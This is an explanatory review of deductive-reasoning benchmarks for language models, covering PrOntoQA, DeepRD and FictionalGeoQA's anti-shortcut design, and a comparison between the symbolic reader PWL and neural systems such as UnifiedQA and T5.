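Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, combined invented words with generated proofs in a dataset called PrOntoQA. It tests whether a model can chain one simple rule of deduction several times. A program creates each question in four steps:

1. It builds an ontology, which here means a chain of three to ten concepts, each one a type of the next. Cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and so on. A concept can also have a property, such as "not herbivorous".
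2. It makes a proof by placing an individual somewhere in the chain ("Fae is a cat") and moving up link by link. Every step uses the rule known as modus ponens: all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore.
3. It turns each link and property of the ontology into an English sentence. These sentences form the context.
4. It asks whether the conclusion of the proof is true, or whether its negation is. An example is "True or false: Fae is not herbivorous."

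The program also adds a distractor, which is an unrelated sentence with the opposite claim, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate." Saparov and He included it to block a shortcut. Without a distractor, the property in the question appears only once in the context, either as "every such-and-such is a vertebrate" or as "every such-and-such is not a vertebrate", so a model can copy whichever version it finds and ignore the rest. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got nearly every question right when there was no distractor.

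"Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners" tested InstructGPT on three kinds of ontology. The true ones use real concepts and real facts. The false ones use real concepts in random order, which produces statements like "All mammals are cats." The invented ones use made-up words, so a wumpus might be a kind of impus. InstructGPT received eight worked examples before each question, and the proofs had one, three or five steps.

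The model did much better with true ontologies than with false or invented ones, and its accuracy on the true ones did not drop between three and five steps. With invented words it handled one and three steps quite well, but at five steps it fell to chance if the context gave the rules in the opposite order to the proof. Its results were slightly worse with false ontologies than with invented ones. False ontologies use familiar words, so they should have been easier than invented ones if unfamiliar words were the main problem. The truth of the facts seems to have helped instead, and Saparov and He found that the model used its stored knowledge to skip steps. The comparison is less clean than the one in SynthWorlds, though, because the true ontologies came from three handwritten ones, while the program generated the others at random.

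### Checking each step

PrOntoQA's sentences are so simple that Saparov and He could also check the model's written reasoning. A program turns each sentence of the model's answer into a logical form, then checks whether the step follows from earlier ones, whether it uses the rule only once or skips ahead, and whether it belongs to the proof of the conclusion.

On five-step problems with invented words, about 93% of InstructGPT's steps were valid under the rule and about 6% were invalid. Its proofs usually went wrong at a valid step that didn't help answer the question. One question stated that Alex is a zumpus and asked whether Alex is hot. The model correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus. It then needed the rule that no dumpus is hot, but instead used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses. It continued from vumpus to numpus, where no given rule applied, made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses,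 arrived back at zumpus, and answered "True".

The greed in the paper's title is the model's tendency to take one of several valid steps without working out where it led. The longer it stayed off the right path, the less likely it was to return. Saparov and He tried two remedies separately on 100 of the hardest problems: showing the model examples of going back after a wrong turn, and sampling 40 answers per question and choosing among them by probability. The share of correct proofs was 55% with the first and 56% with the second, compared with 54.5% before.

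They also asked whether a correct "true" or "false" reliably indicates a correct proof. Across their 48 experiments, answer accuracy tracked the most lenient measure of proof accuracy well and the strictest one poorly. They conclude that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning and that the lenient measure is the right one for proofs. The argument is a little circular, since they choose the proof measure because it agrees with answer accuracy, then use it to justify relying on answer accuracy. The argument also holds only when the distractor is included.

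How a model is trained can determine whether it learns the rule or a shortcut, even on the same data. In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) trained two versions of a small GPT-2 model from scratch on PrOntoQA, one to predict every word of each example and the other to predict only the final answer. On one-step questions unseen in training, the first version reached nearly 100% accuracy and the second about 70%. Both did poorly on two-step questions.

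### Other rules of deduction

PrOntoQA uses a single rule, so a high score on it might not extend to other kinds of proof. Its 2023 successor, PrOntoQA-OOD, covers six rules and proofs that combine them:

- Modus ponens, as before.
- Joining two facts: Fae is a cat and Fae is loud, so Fae is a loud cat.
- Separating them again: Fae is a loud cat, so Fae is loud.
- Adding an alternative: Fae is a cat, so Fae is a cat or a dog.
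- Proof by cases: Fae is a cat or a dog, all cats are furry and all dogs are furry, so Fae is furry.
- Proof by contradiction: if Fae were a cat, something false would follow, so Fae is not a cat.

"OOD" is usually short for "out of distribution", but here it stands for "out of demonstration", meaning unlike the worked examples in the prompt. A proof can resemble text from a model's training and still be out of demonstration. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) summarize the 2023 work as finding that accuracy fell as the correct proof grew longer.

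*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) used the dataset to compare the six rules on 23 open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights). All the models scored above 95% on joining facts, separating them and adding an alternative. Proof by cases and proof by contradiction were much harder. On proof by cases, GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) scored 0%, while a version of OpenELM with 1.1 billion parameters scored 53%. On proof by contradiction, the largest GPT-2 scored 0% and a slightly larger model from another family scored 22%.

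Model family seems to affect reasoning at least as much as size does. In Hsiao and Dutta's own results, an OpenELM model with only 270 million parameters, about a third as many as GPT-2 Large, scored 41% on proof by cases before any fine-tuning. This casts doubt on their conclusion that reasoning improves sharply above certain sizes, around 1.6 billion parameters for proof by contradiction. Another reason for doubt is that the GPT-2 models received three worked examples per question and the others eight, because GPT-2 can't take in longer prompts.

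The worked examples used the same rule as the test question, so these results show which rules are hard for small models but not whether skill at one rule carries over to another. Fine-tuning on examples of all six rules brought the six smallest models above 90% on the four easier rules. Its effects on the two hard rules were erratic. One OpenELM model rose from 41% to 66% on proof by cases, and a SmolLM2 model fell from 19% to zero.

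### Longer and differently arranged proofs

Even a short proof can be unfamiliar to a model. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues used problems that take at most three steps, with premises like "Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere". They fine-tuned eight models on 100,000 of these problems and tested them on new ones. On three-step problems generated by the same program as the training problems, the models' accuracy was between 94% and 98%. It was often lower on two other sets of equally short problems. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 97.2% to 85.6% on one set and 68.8% on the other.

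The other two sets differed in ways that don't affect the logic. Both always put plain facts such as "Alice is not timid" at the end of the list, and one repeated some premises. When Ariyani and colleagues moved the plain facts to the beginning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the steadier models, dropped by up to 14 points. They infer that fine-tuned models rely on shortcuts and that we should expect them to perform worse on any unfamiliar type of problem.

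The evidence supports this for models that have to answer immediately. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers and was not fine-tuned on these problems, scored between 98% and 100% on all three sets at every depth. GPT-4o without written reasoning scored 51.2% on the hardest three-step problems, about the same as guessing.

Testers need harder problems to find where reasoning models fail, but the length of a proof is a poor measure of difficulty. If only one rule applies at each point, a model can follow the rules to the end without planning. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search ahead to know which step to take next.

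In one of their problems, Fae is inesam, an invented word, and the solver must give the next step in a proof that Fae is detmi. Everyone who is inesam is both appddi and imuack, so there are two possible next steps. The solver has to look one step further to learn that being imuack leads to detmi and being appddi does not. This problem has a lookahead of 2 and two branches. Their dataset, DeepRD, has problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches.

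Earlier tests were often shallower than they looked. On the hard part of NLGraph, where a model has to find a route through a network of at least 26 points, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek's R1 96%. But Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that the average lookahead in these problems is at most about 1.8.

On DeepRD's proofs, R1 and o3-mini did well at small lookaheads, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between lookaheads of 10 and 64. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, which have no reasoning mode, collapsed at smaller lookaheads. The full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored about as well as guessing. Guessing at random among B branches gives an accuracy of about 1/B, which is 50% with two branches and 25% with four. At large lookaheads GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, apparently because it gave very short answers and so guessed more often.

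Length limits do not explain the collapse, because the reasoning models rarely reached them and tended to write less as the problems got harder. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's working on 20 problems with lookaheads of at least 300, from a version of the task that uses numbered points instead of sentences. In all 20, R1 had wrongly concluded that there was no route. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a connection that was in the list, then reasoned correctly along the wrong branch. Unlike InstructGPT, the 2022 model, which chose a branch without looking ahead, R1 did search but lost track of the connections it had been given.

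The order of the material mattered here too. Even on numbered problems with no branches, accuracy fell sharply as the chains got longer, but every model was nearly perfect when the connections were in the right order. A model can then read off the answer from left to right. InstructGPT similarly did better when PrOntoQA's sentences followed the order of the proof.

The depths at which these models collapsed are approximate, because they are based on about ten problems per setting. They are also out of date, since R1 and o3 are from the first half of 2025 and the models of late 2026 may not fail at the same depths. Huang and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that leading reasoning models hit abrupt limits at modest depths, but they cite the 2025 experiment as evidence.

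Their own study tests a narrower ability, how far a model can look ahead without writing anything down. They trained small open models to give the next step of a DeepRD-style proof directly, starting with short lookaheads and moving to longer ones whenever accuracy reached 98%. Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, reached 98% on problems with lookaheads up to 256. It reached only about 45% when trained on the full range of problems from the start.

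Progress slowed as training went on. This curve fitted it best:

L = L_max × (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^k))

L is the lookahead the model has mastered, C is the amount of training computation, and C₀ and k set the shape of the curve. As C grows, L levels off toward the ceiling L_max. The estimated ceiling was 82 for Pythia-1.4B, 235 for Pythia-2.8B and 324 for Qwen3-0.6B. Pythia-1.4B had already reached 75 when training stopped, so its estimate is fairly well supported. Pythia-2.8B had reached only 133, so its estimate is mostly extrapolation. All the ceilings apply to this way of training and to models that can't write out their steps.

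With enough training, a lookahead of 200 is no longer out of domain. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the skill extends to other kinds of proof, using a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-1.7B. After it had mastered lookaheads up to 48, they compared it on 14 other reasoning tests with a copy that had trained without the gradual schedule. It did better on 11 of them, by as much as 14.3 points on a version of ProofWriter, a dataset of generated facts and rules. On a lengthened version of PrOntoQA, it scored 57.1% and the copy scored 52.0%. The difference is statistically significant, but guessing gives 50% on true-or-false questions, so a model that was almost perfect on one kind of generated proof was barely better than chance on another. The change of task may explain some of this, since the model had practiced naming the next step and now had to judge whether a conclusion was true.

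## How FictionalGeoQA was built to defeat shortcuts

The sentences in a generated dataset such as PrOntoQA are nearly all alike. Saparov and Mitchell wanted FictionalGeoQA to be closer to real language but simple enough that scores would still mostly reflect reasoning. They also wanted it to be "robust against heuristics". These aims conflict, and several of their choices give up some realism to block a shortcut or make a wrong answer easier to interpret.

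### From a database question to a reading test

FictionalGeoQA's questions come from GeoQuery. *Geoquery*, a project page by UTCS Artificial Intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin, describes it as a system released in 1997 that answers questions about US geography. Each GeoQuery question is paired with a formal query that a program can run on a geography database. One question is "How many people live in the capital of Texas?"

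A language model may be able to answer that from stored knowledge about Austin. To turn such questions into a reading test, Saparov and Mitchell wrote a context for each one containing the facts it requires, added distractors, and replaced the place names with invented ones. For the Texas question, this recipe might produce the following passage, which is an illustration and not an item from the dataset:

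> Lindmouth is the largest city in Norvale. Tarrow is the capital of Norvale. The population of Lindmouth is 240,000. The population of Tarrow is 86,000. The population of a city is the number of people who live in the city.

The question becomes "How many people live in the capital of Norvale?" A reader has to find out that the capital is Tarrow and then look up Tarrow's population, 86,000.

Starting from existing questions avoids the word overlap that SQuAD's question writers created. But Saparov and Mitchell wrote their contexts with the questions in front of them, so the two may still share some wording. Using GeoQuery's questions also narrows the test, because they were meant for a database. They ask for names, numbers and comparisons, never why a city grew or what a writer meant.

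The distractors in the Norvale passage are the two sentences about Lindmouth. They add a second number, so a system has to choose between two. Without them, it could get the answer by returning the only number in the passage for any question that starts with "How many". A system that relies on the fact that capitals are often large will choose the wrong number. Real documents are full of irrelevant facts too, so distractors don't make the passage much less realistic, although few real paragraphs contain so many possible answers to one question.

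The invented names stop a model from using memorized facts about Texas. *SynthWorlds* has stricter rules than FictionalGeoQA for choosing such names, and bans ones like "Torioka" for Tokyo. *NeoQA* (2025), a question-answering dataset built on invented news events, is also stricter, requiring every invented entity to be unlike any real or well-known fictional one. "Wulstershire" might not pass, because it resembles Worcestershire, an English county. This hardly matters for the river question, because nothing about Worcestershire reveals the length of River Elsuir.

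Numbers are a more serious risk, because exact measurements can reveal which real place has been renamed. *SynthWorlds* left numbers out, but a geography test about lengths, areas and populations needs them.

Renaming also makes the test less realistic. People who read about a real place use what they already know to fill gaps and notice mistakes, and questions about an invented place like Wulstershire can't measure how well a system does that.

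### Where the sentences come from

Wherever they could, Saparov and Mitchell took sentences from Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic vocabulary. These make up 67.4% of the sentences in the dataset. They were written for an encyclopedia rather than a test, so their wording varies more than a template would allow. A system can't rely on a few memorized sentence patterns, as it might with bAbI's stories about people walking between rooms.

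Saparov and Mitchell had to write the remaining third by hand, mainly because Wikipedia often gives facts like the length of a river in a table beside the article rather than in a sentence. They made these sentences by turning GeoQuery questions into statements, so "What is the length of [river]?" became "The length of [river] is [number] kilometers." About 90% of the examples contain at least one sentence that isn't from Wikipedia.

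The handwritten sentences may have reintroduced a shortcut. They often contain the numbers that decide the answer, and their wording is the most regular in the dataset. A system that attended mostly to sentences of the form "The length of X is Y" could skip much of the encyclopedia text.

Every sentence also has to make sense by itself. An ordinary article about Tarrow would give its name once and continue with "It has a population of 86,000", but in FictionalGeoQA the second sentence must repeat the name. Although this rule doesn't block any shortcut, it is meant to keep the focus on reasoning, because a system can't fail by misunderstanding what "it" refers to in an earlier sentence.

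This rule is probably the dataset's largest departure from realism, and it makes some shortcuts easier. Because each fact appears right next to the name of its place, a system can find Tarrow's population by searching for "Tarrow". The rule also happens to suit Saparov and Mitchell's symbolic system, which reads one sentence at a time.

Finally, FictionalGeoQA has 600 test questions and no training questions. Leaving out a training set discourages fine-tuning, but people can still train on the test questions. The people who wrote the test also designed one of the systems they compared, so they knew the test even without a training set. A zero-shot test is not very realistic for systems that users would normally fine-tune before use.

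### The labeled subsets

Saparov and Mitchell labeled the questions by the features they contain to report a score for each feature. The last column below gives a rough margin of error, in percentage points, for a system that gets half the questions right.

| Subset | What it contains | Questions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | Words like "longest" or "largest" | 210 | ±7 |
| Lexical ambiguity | A word with several meanings, such as "has" | 180 | ±7 |
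| Objective concept definitions | A definition of a term with an agreed meaning, such as "population" | 170 | ±8 |
| Subjective concept definitions | A rule for a term with no agreed meaning, such as "major" | 150 | ±8 |
| Negation | "Not" and similar words | 102 | ±10 |
| Large contexts | 100 or more sentences | 100 | ±10 |
| Counting | Questions that require counting | 30 | ±18 |
| Arithmetic | Simple calculations | 20 | ±22 |

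The margins come from the usual formula for a proportion:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the system's accuracy and n is the number of questions. The margin is about 4 points for all 600 questions. The arithmetic subset has 20 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 5 points, and a gap of 10 or 15 points between two systems on that subset is very weak evidence that one is better.

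Some of these features come from GeoQuery itself. The University of Texas at Austin's *Geoquery* documentation lists "major" as a basic property of cities and rivers but doesn't explain what makes a river major. A program can run a query that uses this property on the database, but someone with only a passage to read needs a rule. The query language also has a general "largest", which ranks things by an unspecified "size", and separate forms for the largest area, density and population. In English, "the largest state" could mean any of these, so the reader has to choose.

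The objective definitions instead give a symbolic system the information it needs, in the context, to connect phrases such as "people live in" with "population". GeoQuery contains many wordings of the population question, including "How many people live in", "How many citizens in" and "How much population does". A neural model can already connect these wordings without a definition, so a correct answer in this subset isn't much evidence that it used one.

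The subsets overlap heavily, and their sizes add up to 962. Of the 600 questions, 85 have no label, 213 have one, 187 have two, 85 have three and 30 have four. The river question belongs in at least two subsets, negation and subjective concept definitions.

A low score on one subset therefore can't be attributed to that feature alone. Suppose a system handles "not" perfectly but fails every question whose context has 100 or more sentences. If 40 of the 102 negation questions had contexts that long, its negation score would be 62 out of 102, or 61%, and the system would appear to have trouble with "not".

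One remedy is to look only at the 213 questions with a single label. That leaves an average of about 27 per subset, and the margin of error, around 19 points, is too wide for most comparisons. Paired items would be better, because the two questions in a pair can have contexts of the same length and differ only in the word "not".

### Wrong strategies on the river question

River Giffeleney is 413 kilometers long, River Wulstershire 830 and River Elsuir 207. Under the rule, rivers shorter than 400 kilometers are not major, so the correct answer is River Elsuir.

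As shown earlier, word matching picks River Wulstershire, mainly because the river's name repeats the name of the state. Any system that looks for "Wulstershire" is therefore likely to pick the river.

Another strategy, which logicians call negation as failure, is to try to prove that each river is major and to call it "not major" if the proof fails. Nothing in the passage can prove that any river is major, so this strategy wrongly returns all three. GeoQuery's own queries use negation as failure. The query for "How many states do not have rivers?" counts the states for which the database lists no river. That is sensible if the database is complete, but a short passage leaves out many facts.

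Four other faulty strategies get the right answer:

- **Pick the shortest river.** This is the smallest-number shortcut from earlier.
- **Pick the last river named.** The passage introduces River Elsuir after the other two and gives its length last.
- **Ignore every "not".** The rule becomes "Every river that is shorter than 400 kilometers is major", and the question becomes "What rivers in Wulstershire are major?" The two mistakes cancel out, and the answer is still River Elsuir.
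- **Assume that all other rivers are major.** This strategy uses the rule but adds a claim that the passage doesn't make, namely that rivers of 400 kilometers or more are major. The extra claim doesn't affect the answer.

Ignoring "not" is the most awkward of these for the dataset, because the question would naturally count as a test of negation. Only 102 of the 600 questions are in the negation subset, so an otherwise perfect system could ignore every "not" and still score at least 83% overall.

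Small changes to the item can expose all four. Raising the threshold to 420 kilometers, the change suggested earlier, catches a system that picks the shortest river but not one that ignores "not", which would still correctly list River Giffeleney and River Elsuir. Three other changes do more between them:

- Reverse the rule, so that every river *longer* than 400 kilometers is not major.
- Keep the original rule and add a second one: "Every river that is longer than 800 kilometers is major."
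- Keep both of those rules and ask which rivers *are* major.

The table shows the answer each strategy would produce, with ✗ marking a wrong or incomplete answer. In the last version, the strategy of picking the shortest river is replaced by picking the longest, because a system that associates "not major" with small would presumably associate "major" with large.

| Strategy | Original | Rule reversed | Second rule added | Second rule added, asks for major rivers |
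|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rules | Elsuir | Giffeleney, Wulstershire | Elsuir | Wulstershire |
| Match words | Wulstershire ✗ | Wulstershire ✗ | Wulstershire ✗ | Wulstershire |
| Negation as failure | All three ✗ | All three ✗ | Giffeleney, Elsuir ✗ | Wulstershire |
| Pick the shortest (or longest) | Elsuir | Elsuir ✗ | Elsuir | Wulstershire |
| Pick the last river named | Elsuir | Elsuir ✗ | Elsuir | Elsuir ✗ |
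| Ignore every "not" | Elsuir | Giffeleney, Wulstershire | Elsuir, Wulstershire ✗ | Elsuir, Wulstershire ✗ |
| Assume all other rivers are major | Elsuir | Giffeleney, Wulstershire | Elsuir | Giffeleney, Wulstershire ✗ |

No single version defeats all six faulty strategies, but a tester would catch them all by requiring a system to get all four versions right, as in Gardner and colleagues' consistency measure.

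Judging the whole dataset by one item would be unfair, because a shortcut has to work on many questions to produce a high score. Picking the shortest river, for example, is useless on a question about the population of a capital. The variety of the 600 questions therefore also protects against shortcuts, possibly better than the distractors in any single passage do. Testers could measure this protection by writing each faulty strategy as a small program and running it on the full dataset, much as Sen and Saffari did with a program that used only a question's first word.

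Even so, "robust against heuristics" can only mean robust against particular heuristics. The four versions of the river question catch these six strategies because the changes were chosen to expose them. A system that ignores the words "in Wulstershire" would pass all four, since every river in the passage is in that state. To catch it, a tester would need to add, say, a 150-kilometer river in a neighboring state, which the system would wrongly include in its answer to the original question.

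## How a symbolic reader and a neural one compared

Saparov and Mitchell used FictionalGeoQA to test their symbolic system, Probabilistic Worldbuilding from Language (PWL). Like older systems that pair a semantic parser with a theorem prover, PWL turns each sentence into a logical form. It then searches for a set of assumptions (the "theory") that would entail every sentence in the passage, whereas a prover would look for a proof of the answer.

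PWL implements the Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model (PWM), a mathematical model of how a passage could arise in three random steps. PWM draws a theory, then a proof from that theory for each sentence, and finally the words that express each proof's conclusion. PWL starts with only the words, so it has to work back to the meanings, the proofs and the theory that probably produced them.

### From sentences to a theory

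Suppose the passage is "Bill is an animal. Bill is a bird. Every bird is an animal."

PWL first parses each sentence into several of its most probable logical forms, and the theory built so far can change their ranking. If a sentence has two readings and only one fits the rest of the passage well, that reading moves up. The parser turns "Bill is a bird" into "there is something that is named Bill and is a bird", and a later step determines whether this is the Bill from the sentence before.

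Saparov and Mitchell wrote the main grammar rules by hand, such as the one that lets an adjective phrase and a noun phrase form a larger noun phrase. They took inflected word forms from Wiktionary. The parser learned the remaining details from a training set of 55 sentences, 47 nouns, 55 adjectives and 20 verbs. Most of the sentences were about astronomy, so passages about rivers or states were out of domain.

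The second step is to explain each logical form through abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would account for it. When PWL reads "Bill is an animal", it can add that statement to the theory as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. Abduction is easier than theorem proving because the program can create any axiom it lacks, as long as the theory stays consistent. To check consistency, PWL keeps track of sets and rejects a theory in which, for example, Bill is provably both in and not in the set of birds.

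The first explanation is often wasteful. By the end of the example passage, the theory contains three axioms, but the first is unnecessary because it follows from the other two. The third step therefore revises the theory with Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method for exploring a huge number of possibilities through small random changes. PWL might propose to delete the axiom "Bill is an animal" and prove the statement from the rule about birds. It then calculates

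a = [p(T′) / p(T)] × [p(π′ | T′) / p(π | T)] × [g(back) / g(forward)]

T is the current theory and π its proofs, and T′ and π′ are the proposed replacements. The first ratio compares the probabilities of the two theories. It favors the proposal here, since PWM gives smaller theories a higher probability. The second ratio compares the proofs and probably counts against the proposal, because using the rule takes more steps than citing an axiom. The third ratio corrects for changes that PWL proposes more often, where g(forward) is the chance of proposing this change and g(back) is the chance of proposing its reversal. PWL accepts the change if a is 1 or more, and accepts it with a probability of 30% if a is 0.3.

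Because the formula contains only ratios, PWL never has to calculate the total probability of all consistent theories, which would be impossible in practice. PWL also occasionally accepts a worse theory, which lets it move away from an explanation that no single small change would improve.

### Comparing a statement with its negation

For a true-or-false question, PWL adds the statement in question to the passage as if it were one more sentence and measures how well a theory can explain everything together. It then does the same with the statement's negation. For a passage of n sentences, the score is

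score = Σ p(T) × p(π₁ | T) × … × p(πₙ | T) × p(πₙ₊₁ | T)

Here π₁ to πₙ are proofs of the sentences and πₙ₊₁ is a proof of the statement. For each theory that explains both the passage and the statement, PWL multiplies the probability of the theory by the probability of each proof, then adds up the results. There are too many theories to include all of them, so PWL adds up only the distinct ones it found while sampling. Saparov and Mitchell justify this by observing that a few very probable theories make up most of the total. In their first experiment, PWL sampled for 400 rounds and made a series of unrestricted changes every 100 rounds to escape dead ends.

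PWL compares the logarithms of the two scores. If they are within 2,000 of each other, it answers "unknown". Otherwise it answers "true" or "false", depending on which score is higher.

Requiring a gap of 2,000 between natural logarithms, which means that one score is more than 10^868 times the other, makes sense only because of how the model treats names. "Bill is a bird" and "Bill is not a bird" can both be true if there are two Bills. To discourage this, Saparov and Mitchell set the model so that giving two individuals the same name lowers the log probability of a theory by 2,000. If the passage establishes that Bill is a bird, PWL can explain "Bill is not a bird" only by adding a second Bill, and that penalty decides the answer. If the question is whether Bill can swim, one extra axiom is enough to explain either answer, so the scores are close and PWL outputs "unknown".

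PWL can represent degrees of belief, but its three answers in this test depend mainly on whether the statement could be true and whether it could be false, given the passage, and much less on how probable each is.

### Birds and electric circuits

Saparov and Mitchell first tested PWL on part of an existing dataset. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, had built two neural systems that answer questions about short sets of facts and rules and also write out proofs. Both are fine-tuned versions of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters:

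- **All-At-Once** generates the answer and the whole proof in one go.
- **Iterative** generates one conclusion that follows in a single step, adds it to the passage, and repeats until it finds nothing new. It then checks whether the statement in question, or its negation, is among the conclusions. If neither is, it answers "unknown".

They trained both systems on generated theories about people and animals, with sentences like "If someone is blue then they are kind." The out-of-domain part, called Birds-Electricity, uses six small rule sets that people wrote by hand. Two contain the same puzzle about birds in different words, with "Bill is flying" in one and "Bill can fly" in the other. The other four describe toy electric circuits. None of the systems had seen any of its 5,270 questions, and Saparov and Mitchell report these results for the version with the answer "unknown":

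| System | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| PWL, intuitionistic logic | 100% | 0 |
| Iterative T5 | 98.82% | 62 |
| PWL, classical logic | 93.43% | 346 |
| All-At-Once T5 | 91.99% | 422 |

The perfect score is less impressive than the number of questions suggests, because the 5,270 questions come from only 140 theories, and 4,224 of them (80%) use the same twelve general rules. If PWL reads those rules correctly, it has interpreted most of the language it needs to answer those 4,224 questions. A system that misreads one of the rules could get hundreds of questions wrong.

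Saparov and Mitchell acknowledge that the comparison with T5 is imperfect. The T5 systems had to learn from tens of thousands of examples how to reason, while PWL's rules of deduction are built in, so it only has to read the sentences. The result shows that PWL's reading and built-in reasoning work together on unfamiliar material.

Iterative, unlike All-At-Once, isn't purely neural either. Its network generates each conclusion, but an ordinary program runs the loop, stores the conclusions and looks up the answer. This arrangement seems to help on unfamiliar problems. On generated questions that required five steps, Tafjord and colleagues compared versions of both systems that had been trained on shorter proofs. When every unprovable statement counted as false, Iterative answered 98.9% correctly and All-At-Once 72.9%. Iterative's advantage on longer proofs can't explain its lead on Birds-Electricity,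 though, because the proofs there are short and the version of All-At-Once tested there had been trained on longer ones.

### When a wrong answer is a different convention

The sentences, grammar and questions were the same for both PWL rows in the table. Only the program's logic differed, so the choice of logic accounts for all 346 errors.

One of the circuit questions shows how this happens. The passage establishes three things that matter:

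1. The switch is on.
2. The circuit is complete if it has the switch and the switch is on.
3. The circuit is complete if it does not have the switch.

The passage doesn't say whether the circuit has the switch. If it does, the circuit is complete by the second statement, because the switch is on. If it doesn't, the circuit is complete by the third. Classical logic therefore proves the statement that the circuit is complete, but the dataset's label for it is "unknown".

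The proof depends on the law of the excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation is true. Intuitionistic logic is classical logic without this law. To use "the circuit has the switch or it does not", an intuitionist must prove one of the two halves, and the passage supports neither. The dataset's labels follow a similar standard. Tafjord and colleagues count a fact as true only if the passage states it or it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all true. Neither rule about the circuit has its condition met, because one requires the circuit to have the switch and the other requires it not to.

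Under the dataset's convention, "true" is an error. Most people would probably accept the argument by cases, and Saparov and Mitchell think classical logic is a better default for real-world reasoning. With that default, PWL would have finished behind Iterative. It finished first because they could set it to match the labels. The T5 systems had learned the same convention from their training examples, so this was fair, but a system that reasons well by classical logic would lose several points on this test.

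The same disagreement may lie behind some reported mistakes in ProofWriter. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, tested a system in which GPT-4 translates a problem into formulas and the logic solver Z3 solves it. On a different, generated part of ProofWriter, they found six questions labeled "unknown" for which their system had proved an answer, and they treat these labels as dataset errors. But Z3 uses classical logic, which allows arguments that the labeling rule doesn't. For example, from "every bird is an animal" and "Rex is not an animal", classical logic proves that Rex is not a bird. The labeling rule only applies rules forward, from conditions to conclusions, so it would leave the question open. At least some of the six labels could therefore be correct by the dataset's own standard.

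This second kind of argument is also valid in intuitionistic logic, so Saparov and Mitchell are slightly inaccurate when they describe the labels as intuitionistic. PWL's perfect score suggests that the difference rarely or never matters in Birds-Electricity.

### The results on FictionalGeoQA

FictionalGeoQA was much harder for PWL, mainly because the dataset's language is closer to real English. Saparov and Mitchell compared PWL with three kinds of system. The first was UnifiedQA, a 2020 neural model trained on questions from many existing datasets. The second paired Boxer, a semantic parser that handles a wide range of English sentences, with each of two theorem provers, E and Vampire. The third paired PWL's own parser with the same provers.

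PWL answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, UnifiedQA 33.8%, and Boxer 9.7% with either prover. The next table converts each subset's percentages into numbers of correct answers. It leaves out the prover E, which scored the same as Vampire when paired with Boxer and lower with PWL's parser (30 correct answers overall).

| Subset | Questions | PWL | UnifiedQA | Boxer + Vampire | PWL's parser + Vampire |
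|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 600 | 259 | 203 | 58 | 54 |
| Superlatives | 210 | 85 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Lexical ambiguity | 180 | 62 | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Objective concept definitions | 170 | 57 | 57 | 20 | 19 |
| Subjective concept definitions | 150 | 50 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| Negation | 102 | 24 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Large contexts | 100 | 45 | 43 | 14 | 4 |
| Counting | 30 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

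PWL's overall lead of 56 questions is too large to be chance. But 39 of the 56 come from the 150 questions with subjective concept definitions, such as a rule about which rivers are major. On the other 450 questions, PWL got 209 right (46%) and UnifiedQA got 192 (43%), a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PWL was better at using a newly stated rule, but weak evidence that it was better at anything else.

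Saparov and Mitchell also say PWL handles ambiguous words better because it can use what it has read to choose between meanings. PWL is designed to do this, but it answered only three more questions correctly (62 against 59), which is too small a difference to show whether the design helped.

On negation, PWL's lead was nine questions out of 102. This could also be chance, and because the subsets overlap, some of the nine may be due to definitions. UnifiedQA's own negation score is more revealing, because it answered 15 of the 102 correctly (15%), compared with 38% of the questions without negation.

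The objective definitions gave PWL no advantage, probably because UnifiedQA already knew terms like "population" from its training text.

UnifiedQA did better on counting, with six correct answers to PWL's none. The passages contain few things to count, so a model that tends to answer with small numbers would sometimes be right by chance. Six correct answers are too few to tell whether UnifiedQA was counting.

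PWL's accuracy also fell quickly when a question combined several of these features. It correctly answered 134 of the 213 questions labelled with one feature (63%), 73 of the 187 with two (39%), 15 of the 85 with three (18%), and none of the 30 with four. UnifiedQA correctly answered seven of those 30. A symbolic system has to get every necessary part right to reach an answer, whereas a neural model can misread part of a question and still produce the right name.

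### Why the symbolic systems failed

Both versions of Boxer did badly even though Boxer could produce a logical form for every sentence. Saparov and Mitchell found that, for most questions, its representations of the question and the passage didn't match. It often gave the question word the wrong role. In "What river is in Norvale?", a parser making this mistake might treat "what" as the place where something happens instead of the thing asked about. The prover then has to prove something the passage never states, so it fails no matter how good its logic is. Boxer's formulas also represented superlatives too simply for these questions, which fits its score of 0 out of 210.

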